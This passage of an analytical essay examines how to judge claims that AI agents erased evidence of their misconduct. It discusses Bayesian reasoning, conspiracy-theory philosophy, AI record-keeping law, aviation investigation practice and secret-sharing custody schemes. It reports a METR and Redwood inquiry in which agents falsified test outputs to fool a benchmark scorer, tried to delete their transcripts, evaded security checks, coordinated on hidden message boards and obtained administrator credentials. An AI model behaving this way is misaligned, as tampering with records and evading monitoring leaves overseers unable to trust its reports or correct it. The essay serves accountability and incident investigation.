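The 10 percent row also helps explain why erasure claims tend to appear after a search finds nothing. Before the search, erasure accounted for 2 of the 20 percentage points assigned to an incident. Afterwards it accounts for about 2.4 of the remaining 3.5, because the search made an incident without erasure much less likely. Anyone who still believes the incident happened will probably have to believe in erasure too, even though the incident itself is now much less likely.

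Some believers go further and mistakenly treat the clean log as proof of how well the AI covered its tracks. In the same example, the odds of erasure against nothing having happened were 1 to 40 before the search and are still 1 to 40 after it. According to *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020), conspiracy theories predict that there will be no evidence for them. That prediction may come true, but it doesn't support the theory when the rival explanation predicts the same thing.

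### What the agents did to their transcripts

Erasure claims are somewhat plausible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found that AI agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. For the July incident, METR and Redwood found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria put the figure at about half.

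Some of them partly succeeded, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain the small falsified tests mentioned earlier. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should pause and print "REAL", but the transcript shows an immediate reply of "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

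The agents' technique could disguise new transcript entries but not delete old ones, so the steps they took to set it up stayed on record. Many agents wanted to remove earlier entries because they had already seen the hidden string they were supposed to find and thought this would disqualify them. They edited or deleted the logs they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which came from a separate recording system. Some of the agents realised that changing the logs probably wouldn't work.

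METR found no successful deletion of past records up to 13 July, when its investigation period ended, but it could not rule one out because a successful attempt might have erased the evidence. Some agents hoped to trigger a reset that would wipe their recent history, but METR saw no sign that any of them succeeded.

In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, not human investigators, and they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning text. They also often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people, such as one agent that gave a malicious code submission a harmless description. An AI that expected a human investigation might have tried harder to hide its reasoning, so other AIs may not reveal as much in their transcripts as these agents did.

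### Would total erasure leave failed attempts behind?

METR accepts that sufficiently successful tampering might be undetectable from a transcript. But it saw a large gap between the small tests it found and an operation that erased all evidence of itself. If agents had attempted such an operation, METR argues, there should have been some intermediate cases.

Suppose an agent, or a group of agents sharing their methods, needs *n* partial attempts before one succeeds completely. If investigators would notice each partial attempt with probability *s*, the chance that they notice none is

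(1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.3, this is about 3 percent for ten attempts and 70 percent for one. METR's argument is therefore strong if agents have to learn by practice but weak if they can succeed almost immediately.

The July records suggest that the agents learned by practice. On 9 July, the first widely shared technique could only add false text to a genuine result. At least 30 agents had falsified something in their transcripts by the end of that day, but the group did not find a way to hide the genuine result until 11 July. Failures were also visible. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned others to stop an experiment after the volunteers fell silent. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, and no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

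The argument could fail because the formula treats the attempts as independent. An agent that finally gained the power to delete old entries could delete the signs of its earlier failures too. To leave no trace, it would also have to delete its messages to other agents. If it deleted only its own transcript, those messages would remain on the board without an identifiable author. METR found a likely author for 99 of the 100 messages it sampled, so few agents that posted on the board can have deleted only their transcripts. The sample provides no evidence about agents that never posted or that also deleted their messages.

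Agents may also gain access suddenly. Anyone with administrator rights can delete a file without practice, so there would be no reason to expect clumsy attempts first. Agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July and had wider access by 19 July, and METR had no transcripts from that later period. METR's argument makes total erasure unlikely before 13 July but provides little reassurance about the following week.

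Two limits of METR's searches also lower *s*. METR did not look thoroughly for messages in which agents announced a major success at tampering, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed some of the small tests, could have missed subtler cases.

### Distrust that has to keep growing

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty in theories about human plots. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defends such theories against the charge that they are unfalsifiable. Suspects in a cover-up, unlike the particles a physicist studies, may be trying to avoid detection. Richard Nixon in Watergate and Oliver North in Iran-Contra both tried to divert investigators. Keeley argues that a strict demand for falsifiability would have ended those investigations too early.

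Keeley thinks bad conspiracy theories are flawed because believers have to distrust more and more people as the evidence fails to appear. The main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One theory began with a cover-up by a few agents of a single federal bureau. When the FBI and the press did not expose it, believers had to assume they were part of it too.

An erasure claim can grow in the same way. Suppose an AI had a 50 percent chance of cleaning the developer's log unnoticed. The victim's log is also clean, so the believer says that the AI got into the victim's systems too. The same then has to be true of the internet carrier and of an outside archive. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each of these three, the chance that it cleaned all four is

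0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. This assumes that the four break-ins are independent. If all four organisations run the same vulnerable software, one flaw could open them all and the true figure would be much higher.

Keeley also doubts that a large organisation can keep an explosive secret, because somebody will reveal it out of guilt or self-interest. Copies of the same AI model may be less likely than people to do so. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to what the others were doing. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Keeley's argument is therefore a poor answer to a claim that AI agents hid something together, although it still applies to any humans who helped.

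Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, is less forgiving than Keeley about resistance to evidence. Napolitano calls a belief in a conspiracy *C* self-insulated when

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*C*)

for any counter-evidence *E* that the believer might normally encounter. In other words, no such evidence changes the believer's confidence. This could be rational if the believer were certain, but nobody can be rationally certain that a secret plot took place. It could also be rational if the evidence were irrelevant, meaning equally likely whether or not the plot existed. Napolitano argues that all possible counter-evidence can be irrelevant only if the theory is too vague to make predictions.

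Unlike the vague claim that "an AI did something and hid it", the claim that "on 11 July, agents deleted 40 transcripts from OpenAI's storage" can be tested. If it is true, 40 runs should be missing, and there may be messages without authors. If investigators find neither, a believer can add that the agents renumbered the remaining runs and rewrote the messages. Napolitano would call this change ad hoc if its only purpose is to save the claim.

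Adding an assumption to save a theory can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune there. An erasure claim deserves similar patience if each revision identifies another record to check, but much less if the revisions only explain why the last record doesn't count.

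It also matters whether the reason for distrusting a log existed before anyone looked at its contents. One reader may doubt a log because agents had administrator access to the machine that held it. Another may trust Hugging Face's logs until they turn out to be clean, and only then decide that an AI must have altered them. By Napolitano's account, the first reader's distrust can be rational, but the second reader is using the conclusion to dismiss the evidence.

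The hypothesis that a sufficiently capable AI could alter every record fits any evidence but, as Napolitano says of all-powerful conspirators, it makes no genuine predictions. If investigators had no record beyond an AI's reach, the reasonable response would be to suspend judgement rather than conclude that the incident happened.

### Why untestable claims appeal to people

In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) report four experiments suggesting that people hold some beliefs more comfortably when nobody can test them. In *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, Fradera (2015) describes three studies from this research and says each had at least 100 participants.

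In one experiment, participants read a statement from a conference on science and God. Religious participants who read that science might one day settle whether God exists reported significantly weaker conviction than those who read that it could not. In another, political partisans criticised their opponents more extremely when their own beliefs included something untestable.

The other two experiments looked at what people do when facts threaten a belief. When the researchers presented the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, as a threat to religion, religious participants gave more weight to reasons such as the need for God in a moral life, and relatively less to historical and archaeological evidence. In the last experiment, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage saw data on how the children of same-sex couples fared. They were more likely to treat the issue as a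 matter of fact when the data supported their side, and as a matter of opinion when it did not.

If people react to AI incidents in the same way, some who demand the logs today will decide that logs are irrelevant once they see them. In an essay on the research, Friesen and Campbell distinguish calling someone's facts wrong from calling facts irrelevant. Someone who believes an AI erased its traces can do the second while still appearing to discuss evidence.

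The experiments do not show how common this would be. They concerned religion and same-sex marriage, on which people often have strong commitments, and few people are yet as committed to a particular account of an AI incident. No direct replication appears to have been published. The results also apply to a developer's supporters, who could protect a belief in the developer's innocence by the same means.

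### How each side can use "we cannot rule it out"

METR accurately described its evidence when it said that it saw no successful deletion but could not rule one out, but its statement is easy to quote selectively. A critic can truthfully say that even the investigators admit an AI may have destroyed the evidence, and the developer can truthfully say that independent investigators found no successful deletion, though each would be omitting half of the finding.

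A developer whose staff deleted an embarrassing transcript, or never recorded the run, could also blame the AI for the missing file. Investigators should therefore ask who else could have deleted a record, and should want the same evidence that an AI erased it whether the claim comes from a developer or a critic.

The phrase "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 0.1 percent or 40 percent, which is partly why it is so useful politically. A careful report can narrow the range by giving the dates covered, the records searched and the kinds of tampering the search could detect. Redwood's short summary of the investigation does some of this by limiting the finding to 7–13 July and to the transcripts the investigators had.

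Investigators could measure how well their search works by secretly planting altered transcripts among the real ones. Suppose they plant 50 and the search finds 45. If the search would also catch 90 percent of real alterations, and the investigators thought beforehand that there was a 5 percent chance of one, finding none would reduce that chance to about 0.5 percent. This figure is harder to misuse than "we cannot rule it out", but it would apply only to the kinds of alteration the investigators thought to plant.

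### Making an erasure claim testable

Keeping copies off the machine lowers *e* the most. Witnesses can expose a rewritten log, but an AI could still delete the developer's only copy of the contents. The developer should therefore keep another copy on a device that will not erase old entries. Neither witnesses nor a second copy helps if the AI controlled the recorder from the start.

Receipts and logs held by other organisations let investigators check a deletion against something the AI may never have touched. None of these records needs to be excellent. If three of them would catch 80, 60 and 50 percent of incidents, and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that all three miss one is

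0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04

Together they would catch 96 percent, slightly more than the 95 percent in the earlier example.

Numbering the runs lets investigators look for erasure, because deleting run 88 leaves a gap. An innocent fault can also leave one. If ordinary resets wipe the relevant entry 4 percent of the time, close to METR's estimate for the July agents, and erasure always leaves a gap, then a gap has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.04 = 25 in favour of erasure. If the odds of erasure against no incident were 1 to 40 beforehand, the gap raises them to 25 to 40, a probability of about 38 percent if those are the only two explanations. This would justify a serious investigation but not a conclusion. If there is no gap, and nobody could have removed the entry without leaving one, the claim that it was erased is false.

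The person making the claim should also say publicly, before anyone opens the records, which of them would count. Such a statement might specify:

1. What the AI allegedly did, on which system and between which times.
2. Which records should show it, and who holds them.
3. Which records the AI could have altered, and the reason for thinking so.
4. What result would make the claimant withdraw the claim.

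The developer should answer the same questions about its denial, including what finding would make it concede. Everyone would then notice if either side added an excuse after seeing the results. New evidence might still justify changing an answer, but the party changing it would have to explain why.

Publishing the list could show a system that is still running, or a dishonest employee, which records to destroy. Napolitano discusses a similar problem, in which conspirators learn what a theory predicts and change their behaviour to defeat it. They cannot change what they did in a past event, but they may be able to change poorly protected records of it. The claimant can reduce this risk by publishing only a commitment to the list, asking the holders to preserve their records, and revealing the list once the holders have made copies. This has to happen quickly, because internet carriers may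 keep traffic summaries for only a few weeks.

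## Who holds the records, and who can compel, classify or seize them

A request to preserve records works only if the holder is willing and free to comply. Custody means physical and legal control over a record, including the power to grant or refuse access. In most AI incidents, the developer has custody of nearly all the relevant records. Governments can often force the developer, or the companies that serve it, to hand over records or keep quiet about them.

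### Six possible holders

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. It describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deploying businesses, cloud providers and open-source projects. The records are spread across much the same groups, and other bodies could hold copies.

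| Holder | Access | Independence from the developer | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything | None | Its own interests, plus courts, regulators and large customers |
| Cloud provider | Storage, key and network logs, but not always readable transcripts | Partial, since the developer is a customer | Government orders, and fear of losing the developer's business |
| Private auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Depends on who pays and who can end the access | The developer, and anyone with a subpoena |
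| National agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Usually good | Its own government |
| Court | Whatever a party requests and the judge allows | Good | National security claims and sealing orders |
| International body | Whatever states or developers hand over | Good | The states that fund it |

The record holders with the best access tend to be the least independent of the developer. A cloud provider's network records are valuable evidence because the developer cannot edit them. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a cloud provider may lose money if its records damage the developer's reputation.

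A national agency is a poor judge of an incident that its own government took part in. If a model misbehaved on a military system, for instance, the government would be both operator and investigator.

Records held by an international body would be the hardest for any single government to search. A 1946 convention makes the archives of the United Nations inviolable wherever they are, so a national court cannot send police to open them. But no international body appears to have the power to demand an AI developer's logs.

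Private auditors have few protections if they report something unwelcome. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, so a developer could choose not to invite them back.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of a developer opening its own records. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigators would answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI had requested one of these questions, which asked whether the benchmark had contributed. It also chose the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

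Those terms excluded much of what a critic would want to know:

- the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May
- the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the same board to attack other targets
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were adequate

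The investigators could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for most of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the front of the report whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important, and they stated that it had not, except where noted in the text. Readers cannot check this judgment against the omitted material.

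According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked a day before the agreement that outside investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got a large set of transcripts, most with small gaps, and spoke with nine researchers. It did not get access to the main model or the training data.

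In early September, Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* criticised the arrangement because OpenAI had set its own limits on what outsiders could learn, whereas airlines and nuclear operators face investigations under fixed rules. It also described an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Two researchers had found that AI agents were using DseWiki, a German website for web developers, as a message board and had made more than 15,000 edits since May.

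The researchers relied on records outside OpenAI's custody. They read the site's edits and its public server logs, which showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees. The visits suggest people at OpenAI knew about the board, but don't prove that OpenAI's agents wrote the messages. Four anonymous sources told Reuters that some staff wanted to investigate and that others, including members of the legal team, suppressed the effort. OpenAI said the claim about its legal team was false and that it was reviewing the findings.

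METR nevertheless called its inquiry an excellent precedent. OpenAI had given outsiders access while its own investigation was still under way, and had shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. It had also raised the investigators' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work but no payment.

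OpenAI's decision to extend the visit is the strongest point in its favour. The original plan was for two days, which would have given METR only about 285 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it eventually reviewed. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they reported gaps, but it was free not to, and the public would then have received a much weaker report.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that any invited investigator would face. It depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said these concerns had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited again.

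### What the law requires developers to record

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now create some duties to keep records or report incidents.

| Law | Main duty | How long records last | Who receives reports | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control | At least six months | Nobody routinely, but authorities can request the logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
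| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Sets no period for logs | National market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026, with the difficulty described below |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Five years for the unredacted versions of documents they publish | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
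| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers must report such incidents within 72 hours | Five years, as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

None of these provisions requires records to be tamper-evident. A developer could comply with ordinary files that its staff can edit, without hashes, signatures, witnesses or a copy held elsewhere.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. It sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record when each session started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Article 19 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months,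 and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses it. If somebody makes an accusation in the seventh month, either may already have lawfully deleted its logs.

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit and policing, and safety components in some products. A general chatbot or an internal test of hacking skills would not normally qualify. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The logging rules might therefore not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

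In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's logging rules and Article 6, which defines a high-risk system. It did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August. But until Article 6 applies, it is doubtful whether any company has to report under Article 73.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of reporting as early warning and accountability. Article 73 also partly protects evidence, because after a serious incident a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

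Article 55 matters more for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, it has required their developers to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories five days to report serious security breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. They also agree to keep the related documents for at least five years, but the code lets them decide how to protect those documents from alteration.

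The July amendments also gave the AI Office powers over some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order a company to retain data, copy records and seal them during an inspection. It can inspect premises only within the EU, so it cannot enter a data centre in California. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. However, it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not publish a transcript just to settle a public argument.

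California defines a reportable incident narrowly. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

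The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause might cover it. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to file a report. A thief who copied every weight file but hurt nobody would probably not trigger the duty to report.

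An SB 53 report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law exempts reports from public records requests. State officials may share them with legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may be redacted. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027, and the law requires the summary to be anonymised and aggregated.

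SB 53 gives developers a reason to be careful with denials. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. But the law does not require anyone to keep the logs that the state would need to prove a denial false.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions and also keeps reports secret. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version of the State Senate bill would have made developers keep test results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but the final text omits this requirement. Legislators had also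 removed a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York might still require commitments to transcripts without a new law. The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider extra reporting rules, including for information after a critical safety incident.

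### How US authorities can open a record or keep it closed

American authorities can demand an existing log even where no law requires one to be kept. A subpoena orders someone to produce documents or testify. Prosecutors, parties to a lawsuit, some agencies and congressional committees can use one, and the recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. A search warrant lets agents take the material themselves, but a judge must first find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Federal agents used a warrant in January 2026 to seize 2020 election ballots in Georgia.

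Investigators can go to the cloud provider instead of the developer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data it controls even if the server is abroad. A court can also order the provider not to tell its customer, so a developer might not know that the government has a copy of its logs. When Microsoft challenged this practice in 2016, it had received 2,576 of these orders in 18 months, and 1,752 had no end date.

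A secrecy order would prevent the provider from correcting a misleading official account, but it does not stop anyone from later checking the government's copy against a witnessed top hash.

Federal law also lets investigators require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. In civil cases, a judge can order records preserved for much longer.

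A civil court can order an AI company to keep even chats that users have deleted. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, whose deleted chats it normally erased within 30 days. The duty to save new logs lasted until 26 September. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a separate order to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised conversations.

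A preservation order can protect a very large archive against the developer's wishes, but it requires someone to sue first and cannot recover what the developer has already deleted. Federal rules let a court tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company that should have kept them for a lawsuit, but only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A developer with a routine 30-day deletion policy and no warning of a dispute would probably avoid this instruction.

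The government can restrict access to a record it holds by classifying it. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official cannot classify a developer's private log merely because it is awkward. The order also forbids classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But logs from a model on a classified military network would be under government control from the start, and an agency could classify its own analysis of a developer's records, as governments often do with the evidence behind their attributions of cyberattacks.

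The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds*, concerned the Air Force's report on a B-29 bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued, but the Air Force refused to produce the report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2005, partly because details of the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953.

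The government can use the state secrets privilege against private witnesses. In 2022 the Supreme Court let it block testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland, although the press had widely reported the prison's existence. The government might therefore be able to stop a developer from producing its own logs to clear its name.

### Leverage over a company that holds records

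A government may not need a formal order to control records if it can hurt their holder in other ways. Two US actions against Anthropic in 2026 show this kind of leverage, though neither concerned incident logs.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the wider arrangement a licensing system in practice. A developer that could lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to listen if officials informally ask it to release or delay a record.

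The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

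Anthropic resisted publicly and went to court, so a government with leverage over a developer cannot always make it comply. But readers cannot assume that a developer's statement about an incident is free of government influence, especially if it agrees with the government's account. A record holder that sells nothing to the government and needs no licence from it would be harder to influence.

### How air accident investigators divide custody

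Aviation has dealt for decades with the same problem, that the company or state holding the flight recorders may be to blame for the crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rules for investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The state where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, which is meant to prevent accidents and not to assign blame. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, receive copies of relevant documents and attend the reading of the recorders.

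The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses a "party system". It invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge to contribute staff, but excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties help gather facts and may propose conclusions, but the NTSB controls the evidence, decides the scope and writes the report.

At OpenAI these roles were nearly reversed. The company whose product had caused the damage set the scope of the investigation and controlled the evidence, and the investigators worked at its invitation. Under a party system, OpenAI's engineers would still explain the transcripts, but a public agency would hold them and decide which dates mattered.

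The NTSB's party system has its own conflicts of interest. The parties often expect lawsuits, and a RAND study of the agency published in 2000 warned that this could compromise their help. The NTSB still needs them because few outsiders know an aircraft as well as its manufacturer does. AI investigators would depend at least as much on the developer's staff. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had put the datasets together.

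Aviation investigators also use sensitive records without publishing them in full. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the agency publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Investigators of a claimed AI incident could similarly publish the parts of a record that bear on the claim and withhold working attack code or customers' data.

The Annex 13 rules are less reassuring when one state keeps the original records. On 10 April 2010 a Polish government aircraft crashed near Smolensk in Russia, killing President Lech Kaczyński and the other 95 people on board. Annex 13 does not automatically cover military flights, but the two governments agreed to follow it. Russia kept the original flight recorders and the wreckage, and gave Poland copies of the recordings. The first copy of the cockpit recording was about 16 seconds short, and a Polish minister had to collect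 another from Moscow.

The Russian-led investigation blamed the crew in January 2011. A Polish government commission reported in July that the crew had made serious errors, but that Russian controllers had also given them wrong information about their position. Polish experts were able to read one recorder in Warsaw because a Polish company had made it, so Poland had some data that did not depend on Russian copies. Even so, a subcommittee that a later Polish government set up in 2016 alleged explosions on board. The next government dissolved it in December 2023.

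The suspicion came from the countries' history and Polish politics as well as from Russian custody of the tapes. That custody made the suspicion harder to answer, because anyone who wanted to examine the originals needed Moscow's permission.

Custody of the original should matter less for AI logs than for old magnetic tapes, because a digital copy can match the original bit for bit and a copy of a tape never quite does. If both sides hold copies that match a hash published before the dispute, nobody needs to inspect the original. Without an earlier hash, a state or company that kept the only log would be in the same position as Russia.

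### Spreading custody

No single holder is safe from every kind of pressure, so a developer that wants people to believe its records has to give up some control over them.

| Remedy | What it survives | What can defeat it | Cost in secrecy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published commitment | Seizure, secrecy orders and later editing | Destruction of the record | Almost none |
| Full copies in several countries | Seizure or destruction in one country | A court order to a developer that still controls the foreign copies | Every copy is another target for thieves |
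| Encrypted copies with a 3-of-5 key | The loss, refusal or betrayal of any two holders | Collusion among three holders, or an order to a developer that kept the key | Opening the archive is slower, even for the developer |
| Release rules fixed in advance | The developer's change of mind | An injunction, or a dispute about whether the conditions apply | A false claim could force a disclosure |

A developer should first commit to its records by publishing a hash of them, which is the easiest remedy. If agents with a warrant later seize its servers, outsiders can check any version the government releases against the hash. If nobody can produce the records, the hash shows only that the developer had committed to something.

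Copies abroad solve that problem only if the foreign holder is independent of the developer. A US court can order a US developer to retrieve a file from its own server in Switzerland, but would find it much harder to compel a Swiss university that has no obligations to the developer. However, five readable copies of a transcript that describes unpatched security flaws would be very useful to attackers, and privacy or export rules might prohibit sending some of the material abroad.

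Secret sharing reduces that danger. The developer encrypts the archive, gives a copy to each of five holders and splits the key so that any three can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. To split a secret number *s*, the developer chooses random numbers *a* and *b* and a prime number *p*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*)

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. Take *p* = 101, *s* = 42, *a* = 7 and *b* = 3. The five shares are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by calculating

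3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the secret, because each of the 101 possible secrets fits those shares equally well. A real key would be a number of about 77 digits.

Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of giving up what it holds to someone who should not have it, and a separate 10 percent chance of losing it or refusing to cooperate. If the holders are independent, the risks are:

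| Arrangement | Chance of improper disclosure | Chance that nobody can open the archive |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with a readable copy | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Five holders with readable copies | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Five holders with a 3-of-5 key | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |

Splitting the key makes both failures unlikely, whereas keeping five readable copies protects against loss but greatly weakens secrecy. As with witnesses, the figures assume that the holders are independent. If three holders were in the United States, the US government could compel all three. With no more than two in any country, no government acting alone could open the archive or block access to it, although allied governments might cooperate.

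If the developer keeps the whole key, a court could order it to decrypt the archive, and the five holders would not keep the contents secret. If it destroys its copy, it needs three of the holders to read the archive, but any ordinary working logs it keeps could still be subpoenaed. Distributed custody is therefore much better at preventing the loss of evidence than at hiding it from the developer's own government.

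A dishonest developer could also fill the archive with nonsense or hand out shares that do not work. The holders should test the archive regularly by opening a randomly chosen hour of records and comparing the contents with the witnessed top hash. If the developer uses a separate key for each hour, each test exposes only the hour being checked.

Release rules determine when the holders must open the logs. If a claimant names a system, a time and a record that should show the incident, a rule might require the holders to open the logs for the relevant hours to an accredited investigator within seven days. The developer would sign the rule before any incident, when it does not yet know whether the logs will help or hurt it. A court in one country could still order its holders not to take part, but holders in the other three countries could go ahead.

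The conditions for opening the records have to be strict enough to discourage false claims, since a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could invent one to see a developer's transcripts. For the same reason, the holders should open the records to investigators and not to the claimant. If the developer appoints the panel that decides whether a claim qualifies, access will again be under the developer's influence. For a claim about run 88, three holders would open only the records from 02:00 to 03:00. The investigator would check them against that night's top hash and publish the findings.

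## How governments' attributions of cyberattacks were disputed

A government that accuses another state of a cyberattack usually asks the public to believe technical claims without seeing most of the records behind them. Three such accusations followed the attacks on Sony Pictures in 2014, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016 and the Winter Olympics in 2018. In each case more evidence came out later, so it is possible to see what it changed.

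### How investigators attribute an attack

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Investigators first establish how the intruders got in, then what kind of operation it was, and finally who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall at each level, because files on a hacked computer may show which flaw an intruder used but rarely reveal a motive.

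| Clue | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Two pieces of malware, Stuxnet and Duqu, shared code that was not widely available | Many groups use the same common tools |
| Infrastructure | Servers or domain names that also appeared in earlier attacks | Attackers can rent or hijack machines |
| Working hours | Chinese officers whom the US charged in 2014 turned off their systems at lunchtime and on weekends | Easy to fake |
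| Language | The Careto spying software came from computers with Spanish settings | Easy for a skilled group to fake |
| Individuals | A researcher linked a hacker's alias to photographs of a Chinese military building | Depends on somebody's carelessness |
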